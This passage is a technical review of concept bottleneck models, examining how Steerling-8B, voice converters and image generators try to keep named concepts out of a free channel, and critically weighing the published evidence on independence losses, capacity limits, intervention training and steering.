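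They state the mask rate for the language model's validation loss, which they draw at random for each batch from nearly the whole range between 0 and 1. They don't state the mask rate or the batch size for the independence loss. It would therefore be premature to attribute any particular change in the score to a change in masking, but comparing scores across papers or evaluation set-ups would be unsafe.

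### Two forecasts from smaller models

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller versions of Steerling with different amounts of computation and fitted curves to the models' interpretability scores. They report that the independence loss falls as models grow, and conclude that bigger models separate the known and unknown parts better.

They used two kinds of curve. The simpler one depends only on total computation $C$:

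$$m(C) = e + A\,C^{-\beta}$$

Here $e$ is the value that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. For diffusion models, $\beta$ is 0.217 and the curve explains 75 percent of the variance. It predicts a loss of 2.16 for Steerling, but the measured loss is 1.55, which the paper's summary of the results presents as an error in the favourable direction.

The second curve has separate terms for the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. It explains 94 percent of the variance and predicts a loss of 0.62 for Steerling, whose actual loss is two and a half times that. The summary omits this discrepancy, even though the second curve fits the small models better.

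Neither forecast deserves much weight. Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest group of small models. The 90 percent interval for the limit $e$ runs from 0 to 3.7 in the first fit and from 0 to 1.9 in the second, so both fits are consistent with the loss leveling off at the value measured for Steerling. Steerling had also just gone through mid-training with a different data mixture and a revised independence loss. The forecasts show that the data don't determine whether the trend continues.

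Part of the trend may come from dividing by $d^2$. The listed small models range in width from 320 to 3,840 numbers per hidden state, a factor of 12, while their parameter counts grow by a factor of 619. If the total squared covariance between the channels stayed the same at every width and batch size, dividing by $d^2$ would lower the loss 144-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.77 in the parameter count. The fitted exponents are 0.90 for diffusion models and 1.09 for left-to-right models. This is a deduction from the formula and the published sizes, and total covariance may well grow with width. But without variances at each size, much of the apparent improvement could come from the division.

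### The late rise

The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues describe this rise as late-training entanglement of the two concept networks.

They attribute it to two schedules that changed over the same period. The average mask rate rose from 20 percent at the start of training to 80 percent at the end, leaving the model little context late in the run. Training also replaced predictions with labels or ideal targets less often, so the decoder relied more on the two networks' outputs. In their account, both networks came to represent the same information because they had less supervision.

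The timing only partly fits, since the probability of using true concept labels reached its floor of 0.5 halfway through training, well before the rise. The mask rate and the substitution of ideal targets for $\hat u$ were still changing in the final third, but both changed linearly and together, so one run can't separate their effects. Madsen and colleagues write that the effect wasn't visible in their smaller tests of training choices, but the interpretability measures they list for those tests don't include the independence loss. They list concept contribution (the share of the logits that comes from $\hat k$ and $\hat u$) and alignment.

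The rise is probably not a side effect of counting more masked tokens, even if the evaluation followed the training schedule. The average mask rate was already about 60 percent when the final third began, so $M$ would have grown by only a third.

A change in scale is a more plausible partial explanation. If the numbers in both $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ grew by 50 percent, the loss would increase fivefold with no change in correlation. Concept contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85 over the run, but either larger known and unknown parts or a smaller remainder would produce such a rise. The variances of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ over time would distinguish an increase in overlap from a change in scale.

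### A second term for the remainder

Guide Labs tried to repair the problem in mid-training, a run on another 150 billion tokens. By then the model always used its own prediction of $\hat u$, with its gradient cut off before the decoder. Madsen and colleagues found that the old penalty consequently put no pressure on the rest of the hidden state. They replaced it with two terms, each with half the original weight:

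$$\tfrac12\,\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}(\hat u,\hat k)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}(\varepsilon,\hat k)$$

This addresses the gap at $\varepsilon$, but its effect depends on which parts of the model the gradients update. If training can change only $\hat u$, the identity above fixes the sum of the covariances of $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$ with $\hat k$. The two terms together are then lowest when $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$ each have half of that covariance, and neither becomes independent of the concepts. If gradients from the second term also reach $h$, training can shrink the sum. The stated purpose of the new term implies that they do reach $h$, although the earlier description of the objective says that only the unknown network is updated.

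The table gives the independence loss between $\hat u$ and $\hat k$ at each stage.

| Stage | Independence loss |
|---|---|
| Peak late in pretraining | about 2.7 |
| End of pretraining | 1.907 |
| After mid-training | 1.546 |
| After instruction tuning | 2.863 |

Madsen and colleagues credit the two-term loss with the 19 percent reduction in mid-training. They report no mid-training run that kept the single-term loss, and many other things changed at the same time. The mask rate became uniform, substitution ended, the model used fewer concepts per token, dropout of the remainder increased, and the learning rate fell to zero.

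Results from the paper's smaller models suggest that these other changes matter a great deal. In those runs, a final phase with a falling learning rate, fewer active concepts and less use of true labels reduced the independence loss by a factor of 3 to 10, from between 30 and 80 to between 5 and 20. The paper describes no second term in those runs. A 19 percent reduction is small by comparison, so it is weak evidence for the new loss.

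Instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, then raised the loss by 85 percent, above its pretraining peak, although the two-term penalty was still active. The paper calls this change a decrease, but it also reports more overlap between known and unknown concepts, which is consistent with an increase. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict at this stage because they differ more between a user's request and the answer than between neighbouring passages of ordinary text. The mid-training figure of 1.55 is not a reliable guide for editing concepts in the instruction-tuned version.

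### Outside use of the model

*Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), a study from outside Guide Labs, intervened on Steerling-8B through an interface that replaces the predicted concept activations with chosen values. This tests the known channel more directly than covariance does. The study's title gives its overall conclusion, that mechanistic methods cannot correct language model errors "despite near-perfect internal representations".

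That conclusion covers several methods and another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, so it isn't specifically about the covariance penalty. The study also describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, but Guide Labs classifies only 8 percent of them under medicine. A failed correction could therefore have causes other than leakage, such as a missing or poorly matched concept. Distinguishing these causes from leakage would require probing $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$ for the same concepts that the intervention changes.

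## Limiting the capacity of the free channel

The penalties described so far try to keep named concepts out of the free channel without reducing its size. A designer can instead make the channel too small to hold everything. As with the rate-based bound of Moyer and colleagues, a second copy of the smile uses capacity without improving the image, so a channel with no spare capacity should drop that copy first. Limiting capacity requires no adversary and no estimate of mutual information.

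A yes/no concept takes up at most one bit, while the rest of a photograph takes thousands. To exclude a concept such as smiling and nothing else, a limit on the free channel's capacity would have to be accurate to within one bit.

### Finding the right size in a voice converter

Some of the clearest tests come from voice conversion, which changes who seems to be speaking but keeps the words. The labelled concept is the speaker, and the free channel carries the words and intonation. In *AUTOVC*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder whose decoder receives a speaker vector from a separate network. They built it with free codes of three sizes and trained a new classifier to recognise 40 speakers from each code. The second column below is calculated from the width and time resolution of each code. The input has 5,000 numbers per second.

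| Free code | Numbers per second | Reconstruction error | Speaker recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16 | 34.6 | 7.5 |
| Normal | 125 | 8.59 | 12.0 |
| Wide | 4,000 | 3.85 | 70.5 |

The wide code reveals the speaker's identity, while the narrow code loses much of the speech as well as the identity. The normal code is a reasonable compromise, though its reconstruction error is more than twice that of the wide code, and a classifier still identifies the speaker from it 12 percent of the time, well above the 2.5 percent expected from guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the wide model also lacked one of the loss terms and the classifier was scored on its training data.

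Qian and colleagues also compared their model with an earlier voice converter that used an adversary. On the same 20 speakers, a new classifier reached 45.1 percent on the adversarial model's code and 14.2 percent on their model's code. The two systems differ in more than the suppression method, so the comparison doesn't show that capacity limits are better in general.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiment. They prove that, with a code of the right length, there is an ideal solution in which the leakage per frame (a short slice of sound) approaches zero as recordings get longer. But identifying one of 40 speakers takes only 5.3 bits, however long the recording is. The number of bits per frame therefore also approaches zero as recordings get longer, so even a code containing the speaker's full identity would meet this condition.

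The principle also requires a tight limit. *Unsupervised Speech Decomposition via Triple Information Bottleneck* (2020), which splits speech across several channels, concludes that when a channel's limit is binding, an autoencoder passes through it only what the other channels cannot provide. If the free channel has spare capacity, the limit does not stop it from also carrying a copy of the named concepts.

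### What each limit restricts

Designers can make a channel smaller in several ways, and most of them don't directly limit the number of bits.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | How many numbers $u$ contains | How much each number encodes |
| Low rank | How many independent directions $u$ can vary in | Any code within those directions |
| Top-$k$ | How many units can be active at once | Which units, and how strongly |
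| Codebook | How many different codes are possible | What the codes stand for |
| Noise with a rate penalty | The average number of bits | Which bits |
| Dropout | How reliably each entry arrives | Anything the encoder repeats |

Of these, only the codebook sets a fixed maximum in bits. For example, a choice among 512 entries carries at most nine bits. A single real number could in principle encode a whole photograph in its decimal places, although ordinary networks are poor at learning such codes.

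The usable range of capacities can be fairly wide. *LinearVC* (2025) varied the rank of the content representation in a voice converter. Sixteen dimensions were enough to keep the character error rate of the converted speech below 4 percent, and 24 gave the best intelligibility. Similarity to the target speaker improved as the rank rose to 200 and then declined, probably because information about the original speaker began to leak. The final system uses a rank of 100 as a compromise.

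Codebooks remove most speaker information in some speech models but not in others. In *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019), a codebook discarded most information about the speaker's identity and gender but kept the phonetic content. *TVTSyn* (2026) plotted content codes by speaker and found looser clusters after a narrow layer or a codebook, though this evidence is only visual. *Kanade* (2026) tested two speech codecs, FACodec and TiCodec, and found most of the speaker information in their content tokens. Swapping in another speaker's voice also failed in those codecs. A codebook can evidently be large enough to hold both phonetic content and speaker information.

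Reducing the time resolution is another option. *Controllable Singing Style Conversion with Boundary-Aware Information Bottleneck* (2026) averages the content features over each speech sound, so they can't encode rapid changes in singing style. When the researchers removed this averaging, listeners noticed more leakage of the original style and judged fewer conversions successful.

Dropout sets random entries of $u$ to zero during training, and its advantage is that the designer can adjust it to the material. *VaSAB* (Bous and Roebel, 2023) uses it in a voice editor whose labelled attribute is pitch. For singing, it keeps each of the code's 64 entries with probability 3/64, which reduces the channel's capacity to about three entries. It allows the equivalent of eight entries for speech and the full code for unvoiced sounds, which have no pitch to leak.

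Listeners rated the naturalness of the results from 1 to 5. When the pitch of singing was raised by 16 semitones, the version trained on singing scored 3.42, compared with 1.87 for an older model with a fixed three-entry code. When the singing was reconstructed without a pitch change, they scored 3.83 and 4.03, a difference within the margin of error.

For some training samples, Bous and Roebel also drop either the whole code or none of it. When the whole code is missing, the decoder has only the pitch, so it has to learn to rely on the pitch, whereas ordinary dropout only limits how much information the code can carry. This all-or-nothing dropout was essential when the code had 64 entries, and it worked best when applied to 10 to 20 percent of samples.

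Even severe dropout can let a single concept through. If an encoder writes a yes/no concept into all 64 entries, and each survives with probability 3/64, the chance that at least one copy arrives is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{61}{64}\right)^{64} \approx 0.95$$

Those copies take capacity away from everything else, which gives training a reason to avoid them. But the limit itself doesn't rule them out.

### When the free channel goes empty

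A limit that is too strong can leave the free channel with no information. In a variational autoencoder, this is called *posterior collapse*. The encoder produces the same distribution of codes for every input, and the decoder learns to ignore $u$.

The arithmetic of a rate penalty shows how it happens. Suppose a picture has several independent, normally distributed details, and training tolerates a squared error of $D$ in each. The most economical code then spends

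$$\max\left(0,\;\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\right)$$

bits on a detail with variance $\sigma^2$. With $D=1$, a detail with variance 16 gets two bits, one with variance 4 gets one bit, and one with variance 0.5 gets none. A stronger penalty raises $D$. At $D=4$, only the first detail survives, and at $D=16$ the code is empty.

If the decoder uses $\hat c$, the order in which the penalty removes information from $u$ depends on the variance that remains once $\hat c$ is known. A concept that $\hat c$ describes perfectly has no variance left, so the penalty removes it first, as intended. But a concept that $\hat c$ often gets wrong can stay in $u$ even after the penalty has removed smaller unlabeled details, such as an earring, because some of its variance remains.

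Posterior collapse is easy to overlook because a collapsed model does well on most leakage tests. A probe on $u$ does no better than the base rate, every covariance is zero, and the decoder follows $\hat c$ because it has no other information about the image. But switching off a smile also changes the face to a different person's, which only a check on the rest of the image would reveal.

The narrow voice model had not collapsed, since its code still identified the speaker three times as often as chance, but its reconstruction error was four times that of the normal model. A tighter limit reduces quality even before collapse. *Disentangled Feature Learning for Real-Time Neural Speech Coding* (2022) describes the same trade-off in speech compression, where a lower bitrate generally separates speaker from content better but makes the audio worse.

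### Three ablations in Steerling

Steerling's free channel has two parts, the unknown concepts $\hat u$ and the remainder $\varepsilon$, and its developers tested limits on both. They did so in models of about 1.5 billion parameters, mainly to save computation and make the model easier to interpret. (The training length is uncertain, because Madsen and colleagues give it as 30 billion tokens in one place and 20 billion in another.)

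| Change | Language performance | Share of logits from $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Five unknown concepts per known one, not three | No gain | No difference |
| Rank 256 for the unknown concepts' vectors | Unchanged | About 0.90 → 0.80 |
| No remainder | HellaSwag about 0.36 → 0.31 | 1.0 by construction |

None of these comparisons includes a probe, a steering test or the independence loss. They show where information goes when one route has less capacity, but not whether the free channel still carries information about the named concepts.

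The first change raises the number of unknown concepts from 101,196 to 168,660. Both versions presumably used the default rank of 256, in which case $\hat u$ can vary in at most 256 directions whether it combines 100,000 vectors or 170,000. The experiment therefore varied the number of unknown concepts much more than the capacity of the channel, so it does little to show whether the smaller channel had enough capacity.

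The rank limit comes from writing the matrix of unknown concept vectors as a product, $U = AB$. If the unknown activations form a row vector $a$, then

$$\hat u = (aA)B$$

and the intermediate result $aA$ has only 256 entries. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduces the matrix from about 415 million numbers to 27 million. In the ablation, the combined share of the logits from $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, so the remainder's share doubled from 0.10 to 0.20.

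That shift explains why the limit did not reduce language performance. The three parts always add up to the hidden state $h$, so whatever $\hat u$ can no longer represent goes into $\varepsilon$, and the final layer receives the same sum. Named concepts can move into $\varepsilon$ as easily as anything else, so limiting one part of a free channel does little to keep them out while another part remains unrestricted.

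Removing the remainder stops concepts from passing through it, but validation loss rose from the start of training and never recovered. The model's score on HellaSwag, a benchmark where a model chooses the most plausible of four endings, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. Since guessing scores 0.25, the model lost nearly half its margin over chance. Madsen and colleagues judged this drop in performance too large and kept the remainder. Ismail and colleagues also found a drawback to removing the unknown embedding from an image generator.

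The size of the loss may be specific to this set-up. If the model without a remainder kept the default rank of 256, its entire free channel had 256 directions, while the hidden state had 2,304 dimensions. A full-rank $\hat u$ might have done much better. The training schedule could also have contributed. Substituting labels and ideal targets gives the decoder the full hidden state during part of training, but the decoder of a model without a remainder never receives it in use.

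### Dropping the remainder some of the time

As a compromise, Steerling keeps the remainder but applies dropout to it, at a rate of 10 percent in pretraining and 30 percent in mid-training. Where dropout removes it, the final layer has to predict the token from $\hat k+\hat u$. If the remainder carried useful information, the prediction gets worse, which discourages the model from relying on the remainder.

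Whether dropout on $\varepsilon$ helps the named concepts depends on where the information goes instead, since a copy in $\hat u$ would compensate for the dropout as well as one in $\hat k$. In mid-training, however, the language-modelling loss can't send gradients back through $\hat u$, so when the remainder $\varepsilon$ is dropped, they can reach the rest of the network only through $\hat k$. This should strengthen the known channel. But $\hat k$ may also start to carry unlabelled information, because by the end of mid-training the model no longer substitutes true labels for its predictions.

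The share of the logits from $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ rose from 0.851 to 0.876 in mid-training and to 0.893 after instruction tuning, which leaves more than a tenth to the remainder. The score adds $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ together, so it would rise just as much if the free channel's own concepts had taken some of the remainder's share.

### The fall in the independence loss after annealing

A top-$k$ limit lets only the $k$ most active concepts contribute for each token. In mid-training, Steerling keeps 32 known concepts and 128 unknown ones. Madsen and colleagues introduced the limits to make attribution readable, since each logit then depends on at most 160 concepts plus the remainder.

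The smaller models in their scaling study received the same limits during annealing, the final training phase, when their independence loss fell 3- to 10-fold. The tighter free channel may have reduced leakage, but other changes in that phase could also explain the fall. The learning rate and the use of true labels both fell to zero, and the limit on the known part apparently loosened from 16 concepts to 32.

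The treatment of $\hat u$ also changed, but the published descriptions of the change conflict. The relevant setting was changed to 1.0, which by its original definition means that training always replaces $\hat u$ with its ideal target, but in the description of annealing means that the model relies fully on its own prediction.

Even if the top-$k$ limit caused the whole fall in the loss, leakage might not have changed. Because the loss depends on the scale of $\hat u$, shrinking $\hat u$ by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2 would produce the same reduction. Keeping only 128 of the sum's 101,196 terms could easily shrink $\hat u$ that much. A cleaner test would apply the limit to a finished model without further training, then compare correlations and probe results with and without it. Madsen and colleagues don't report such a test.

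### How much 128 active concepts can encode

A limit of 128 out of 101,196 sounds severe. However, the choice of which concepts are active is itself a code. The number of bits it can carry is the logarithm of the number of possible choices:

$$\log_2\binom{101{,}196}{128}\approx 1{,}412 \text{ bits per token}$$

Naming the active concepts in the known channel takes far fewer:

$$\log_2\binom{33{,}732}{32}\approx 364 \text{ bits per token}$$

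The unknown part could therefore record the known channel's whole selection almost four times over. These figures exclude how strongly each concept is active, which adds capacity on both sides, and the remainder, which has no top-$k$ limit. The rank limit doesn't rule out such copying either, because 256 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 4,096 bits.

The labels take even fewer bits to encode than the known channel's selection. Each chunk of text has about eight labelled concepts, and choosing them from 33,732 takes about 105 bits for the whole chunk. The free channel has 1,412 bits available for every token in the chunk.

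These are maximum capacities, and a trained network will use only part of them. The other losses may well make it less likely to copy the concepts. But the top-$k$ limit alone can't rule out a copy, even if $k$ is reduced. Steerling's vocabulary has 100,281 tokens, so identifying the next one takes at most 16.6 bits, and choosing one unknown concept out of 101,196 can carry the same amount. With a single active concept, the free channel could therefore still encode the next token in principle, and a token such as "plaintiff" reveals that the text is legal.

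## Training the generator to obey interventions

Penalties and capacity limits act on the free channel but don't guarantee that the decoder follows the known channel. Training on interventions targets the decoder's behaviour directly, because the loss rises when an edited concept doesn't show in the output. Kulkarni and colleagues use this training for a concept bottleneck autoencoder, which they insert into a pretrained image generator.

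### The autoencoder inside a frozen generator

The method splits the generator into a first half $g_1$, which turns random noise into internal activations $w$, and a second half $g_2$, which turns $w$ into an image $x$. The autoencoder sits between them. Its encoder $E$ takes $w$ and outputs concept scores $\hat c$ and an unsupervised embedding $u$ of 40 numbers. Its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activations as $w' = D(\hat c, u)$, which $g_2$ turns into an image $x'$. Training updates $E$ and $D$ and leaves the generator frozen.

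A yes/no concept such as "smiling" has two scores, one for yes and one for no, so a model with eight such concepts and 40 free numbers passes 56 numbers through its bottleneck. To edit an image, the user swaps the two scores, for example from $(4,-3)$ to $(-3,4)$, which keeps the values within the range the decoder was trained on. The swap doesn't change the sum of the scores, and the concept loss depends only on their difference. If the decoder receives the raw scores, as the formulas imply, each pair's sum is therefore an extra number that no label constrains and no edit changes. The model then has, in effect, 48 free numbers rather than 40.

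The concept labels come from a classifier $M$ that looks at the generated images. Kulkarni and colleagues tried three versions of $M$: a set of ordinary classifiers trained on labelled photographs; CLIP, which matches images with text and needs only the concept's name; and CLIP adapted with 128 labelled photographs. They advertise training without labelled real images, but their main comparisons use the classifiers that need them.

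### Five losses

For each intervention, training picks a concept at random and swaps its scores to get $\hat c^*$. The decoder and the rest of the generator then produce edited activations $w^* = D(\hat c^*, u)$ and an edited image $x^* = g_2(w^*)$. Let $y^*$ be the labels of the original image with only the chosen concept changed. The training losses are:

- $\mathcal L_{r_1}$, the squared error between $w$ and $w'$
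- $\mathcal L_{r_2}$, the squared error between the images $x$ and $x'$
- $\mathcal L_c$, the cross-entropy between the classifier's labels $M(x)$ and the concept scores
- $\mathcal L_{i_1}$, the cross-entropy between $y^*$ and the classifier's verdict $M(x^*)$ on the edited image
- $\mathcal L_{i_2}$, the cross-entropy between $y^*$ and the concepts that the encoder reads from $w^*$

Because $y^*$ includes every named concept, $\mathcal L_{i_1}$ also penalises an edit that adds a smile but removes lipstick. It does not penalise changes to anything without a label, such as the person's identity.

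The encoder and decoder train together, so training could lower the last loss by producing a signal in $w^*$ that the encoder classifies as a smile but that doesn't affect the output of $g_2$. Only $\mathcal L_{i_1}$ tests the generated image. In a diffusion model, it is unclear how even that test works, because $g_2$ outputs an estimate of the noise instead of a finished image. Kulkarni and colleagues take the labels from the original clean image in that case, but they don't explain how $M$ then evaluates an edited one.

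None of the losses measures overlap between $\hat c$ and $u$, and the method has no orthogonality term. Kulkarni and colleagues say that the intervention losses "implicitly" discourage named concepts in $u$, because an edit leaves $u$ unchanged, but they report no probe of $u$. They collected the ten generated faces that most strongly activated individual entries of $u$, and found one entry for sunglasses and another for earrings. This suggests that $u$ carries some unlabelled features, as intended, but doesn't show whether it also carries named concepts such as smiling.

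### Override without removal

A toy model shows what an intervention loss can and can't do. Let the concept be $c=\pm1$, and let the free channel hold a copy of strength $r$, so $u=rc$. The decoder draws a mouth $m = a\hat c + bu$, where $a$ and $b$ are its weights on the two channels. Reconstruction requires $m=c$ when $\hat c=c$. An intervention sets $\hat c=-c$, leaves $u$ alone and requires $m=-c$. The two squared errors add up to

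$$(a+br-1)^2 + (-a+br+1)^2 = 2(a-1)^2 + 2(br)^2$$

Any mixture with $a+br=1$ minimizes the reconstruction loss alone, including $a=0$, where the decoder ignores the user's interventions. With the intervention term added, the loss is minimized only when $a=1$ and $br=0$, so the decoder must follow the known channel. This doesn't guarantee that the copy in the free channel disappears ($r=0$), because $br$ is also zero if the decoder ignores the copy ($b=0$).

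Under small gradient steps, $r$ and $b$ shrink together while $r^2-b^2$ stays constant. If the copy's strength starts at $r=1$ and the decoder's weight on it at $b=0.5$, the weight falls to zero while the strength falls only to 0.87. The loss then no longer changes the copy. The training objective itself thus leaves the concept present in $u$ but unused by the decoder, so a probe would recover it perfectly even though every edit works.

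In a real generator, an ignored copy of the original concept in $u$ may still waste capacity, so the 40-number limit puts some pressure on the autoencoder to drop it. The copy can also cause a failure that the intervention loss does not detect. The decoder can compare the copy with $\hat c$ to distinguish edited codes from ordinary ones. It could then reconstruct ordinary faces accurately but generate a different smiling person whenever the copy and $\hat c$ differ. The reconstruction losses wouldn't prevent this because they never apply to edited codes. If $u$ were independent of the concepts, the decoder could not distinguish edited codes from ordinary ones, and what it learned from reconstruction would carry over to edits.

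### Steerability, image quality and cost

The table gives steerability in percent. The last column shows results for a different kind of edit, found by searching for a small change to $w$ that makes the encoder predict the requested concept.

| | 2024 bottleneck generators | Autoencoder, scores swapped | Autoencoder, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, faces, 8 concepts | 25.6 | 47.1 | 59.9 |
| GAN, faces, 40 concepts | 23.1 | 45.5 | 58.3 |
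| GAN, birds | 21.3 | 19.9 | 45.1 |
| Diffusion, faces, 8 concepts | 13.8 | 23.1 | 37.5 |
| Diffusion, faces, 40 concepts | 12.6 | 23.6 | 36.2 |
| Diffusion, birds | 14.8 | 25.8 | 37.3 |

Only the swapped scores test whether the decoder obeys the known channel. The search sends the altered activations straight to $g_2$, bypassing $D$ and $u$. Kulkarni and colleagues drew the same conclusion and built a concept controller, which has no decoder or free channel and is no longer a bottleneck. It steered 50.8 percent of the GAN's faces.

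Swapping scores nearly doubles the success rate on faces but doesn't help the GAN trained on birds. The comparison is approximate because Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't reproduce the 2024 results with the released code, so they copied the published numbers. They also count edits that switch a concept off, whereas Ismail and colleagues only switched concepts on.

The results vary by concept. "Mouth open" rose from 8.2 to 51.3 percent and "high cheekbones" from 9.8 to 48.1, while "male" fell from 53.7 to 35.0 and "wavy hair" from 30.5 to 27.6. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across concepts, which is true of the search but not of the swapped scores. The two large gains are for features that usually accompany a smile. They may have improved because single swaps train the decoder on unusual combinations, such as an open mouth without a smile.

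On StyleGAN2, inserting the autoencoder raised the FID from 7.66 to 9.52, while the 2024 bottleneck raised it by only 0.1. With the autoencoder, edited images scored 9.65, barely worse than unedited ones. This is some evidence that the decoder doesn't produce the same few faces after an edit, since that loss of variety would raise the FID.

Training the autoencoder took 14 GPU-hours for StyleGAN2 and 29.5 for a diffusion model. Kulkarni and colleagues estimated 50 and 240 GPU-hours, respectively, for the 2024 method, using the times needed to train the underlying generators. The autoencoder method needs a generator that is already trained, so it saves computation only for users who have one.

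### How much the intervention losses contribute

Kulkarni and colleagues removed losses one at a time from the StyleGAN2 version, once with labels from CLIP and once with labels from the supervised classifiers. They kept $\mathcal L_{r_1}$ and $\mathcal L_c$ in every configuration.

| Additional losses | CLIP: steerability (%) | CLIP: FID | Supervised: steerability (%) | Supervised: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
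| None | 6.0 | 11.1 | 33.4 | 15.2 |
| $\mathcal L_{r_2}$ | 6.5 | 9.9 | 38.7 | 11.3 |
| $\mathcal L_{r_2}$, $\mathcal L_{i_1}$ | 10.0 | 12.4 | 38.8 | 12.7 |
| $\mathcal L_{r_2}$, $\mathcal L_{i_2}$ | 13.0 | 13.6 | 37.0 | 18.6 |
| All three | 20.6 | 12.8 | 40.3 | 9.5 |

The two intervention losses triple steerability with CLIP's labels but add only 1.6 points with good labels. With good labels, 38.7 percent of interventions already succeeded in a model trained without these losses, so most of the autoencoder's success there has another cause. Possible causes are the narrow bottleneck and the frozen generator, whose activations may already separate smiles from other features. The paper doesn't test either.

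Noisy labels could explain the difference between the two sets of results, since they encourage leakage, which leaves more for the intervention losses to correct. Part of the gain with CLIP may also come from better concept predictions, whose accuracy rose from 59 to 67 percent when both losses were added.

With supervised labels, $\mathcal L_{i_2}$ on its own lowered steerability and made the images much worse, as one would expect if the encoder and decoder had found a private signal. But it helped more than $\mathcal L_{i_1}$ did with CLIP's labels, so a private signal can't fully explain the results. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of one or two points could be chance.

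### Steerling's trouble with steering

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B without any interventions at first, and found at the end of pretraining that the model did not steer reliably. Its steering method does not set a concept's probability by hand. It takes the concept's learned vector, scales it to unit length as $e_c$, and adds it to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

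$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \gamma e_c$$

The strength $\gamma$ differs between concepts, so that the largest effect on any token's logit is the same for all of them.

This operation is only loosely connected to the known channel. Steerling's known part, unknown part and remainder always add up to the hidden state, so the added vector reaches the final layer whichever part contains it. The text can therefore move towards the concept even if the concept's own probability doesn't change.

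To test steering, Guide Labs generated 128 tokens from a fixed prompt for each of 72 random concepts. A separate language model, Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, gave each text one score from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and another for quality. The harmonic mean combines the two scores and is low if either is low.

| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
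| Pretrained, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short mid-training, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short mid-training with steering phases, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full mid-training with steering phases, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Steering also generalised poorly to less frequent concepts. About a third of these never activated at any steering strength, and their probabilities in the bottleneck stayed near zero. Guide Labs attributes both problems to the absence of injected vectors in training.

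### The steering phases

Guide Labs therefore added four short steering phases of 90 steps each near the start of mid-training. They use about 400 million tokens of text with a concept label on each relevant token, because the chunk-level labels don't show where a concept should appear. Training injects a concept's vector at the masked positions that carry its label, a set called $\mathcal I$, and adds two losses to the language-modelling loss:

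$$\mathcal L_{\text{respond}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal I}\log k_{c,t}, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{express}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal I}\log P_t(\mathcal T_c)$$

The respond loss pushes the concept's probability $k_{c,t}$ towards 1, so that the bottleneck registers the injection. The express loss raises the total probability $P_t(\mathcal T_c)$ of words that are unusually common in text about the concept, which for tenancy law might include "landlord" and "lease". Training switches off the concept, reconstruction and independence losses during these phases.

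In the image method, Kulkarni and colleagues ask for a smile where the original face has none, so the known and free channels conflict and the decoder has to learn which to follow. Steerling's phases inject a concept only where the text already expresses it. The two channels therefore agree, and the losses don't train the model to follow the known channel when the free channel encodes another topic.

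The fairest test of the phases is the table's pair of short runs, which used the same 10 billion tokens of ordinary data. The phases raised the concept score by 0.036 and the quality score by 0.150, with little change on standard benchmarks. Most of the rise in the concept score since pretraining, from 1.072 to 1.208, happened without the phases. They seem mainly to have helped the model write fluently while a vector is being injected. Guide Labs also reports that the model now activated the target concept in a single injection step, but doesn't say how many of the unresponsive concepts recovered.

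After full mid-training, the harmonic mean was 1.148, just below the 1.156 that prompting had reached after pretraining. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reported an earlier evaluation, with scores of 0.783 for concept and 1.371 for quality over 100 concepts and 20 prompts each. The set-up was different, as the unsteered quality of 1.633 suggests, so the two sets of scores don't show a change over time.

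All these scores are for adding a concept. Removing one is a harder test of leakage, because a copy in the free channel can keep the topic in the output. In February 2026, Nguyen demonstrated removal on a single example, about a landlord and a deposit, by deleting the concept's contribution at the bottleneck. Guide Labs' later method subtracts the concept's vector from the hidden state and also lowers the logits of the words that the concept promotes. Lowering the logits makes those words less likely whichever channel produced them, so it can counteract a leak without removing it.

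### An outside test of the concept layer

*Interpretability without actionability* tested changing the concept probabilities directly, using descriptions of patients written by a physician. Steerling missed 85 of 132 hazards. For each case, the researchers chose 20 hazard-related concepts and set them to fixed values. The best setting corrected 20 percent of the misses but lost 53 percent of the correct detections. This was no better than changing random concepts ($p=0.84$). Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement from the month before, gives a training total of 1.35 trillion tokens, which matches the total after mid-training. The tested version had probably been through the steering phases, then, but those phases train the model to respond to injected vectors, not to altered probabilities.

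The result is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks. That best setting was zero, which switched the hazard concepts off. Since 99.92 percent of concept activations were already below 0.01, this should have changed very little, yet more than half of the correct detections disappeared.

Random sampling may explain this. The study used sampling for the baseline answers and mentions deterministic decoding only for experiments on its other model. Steerling detected 36 percent of the hazards at baseline. If every answer were an independent draw with that chance of success, 36 percent of the misses would turn into detections and 64 percent of the detections would be lost. Switching off random concepts gave 31 and 62 percent.

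The researchers instead suggest that the concept layer contributes little and that the model uses other pathways. The sparsity doesn't support this, because 0.08 percent of 33,732 concepts is about 27, close to the 32 that Steerling keeps by design. Raising the hazard concepts to levels typical of correct detections did no better (22 percent corrected, 51 percent lost), and that failure is more relevant. Either leakage or the same sampling noise could explain it.

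### Satisfying the judge

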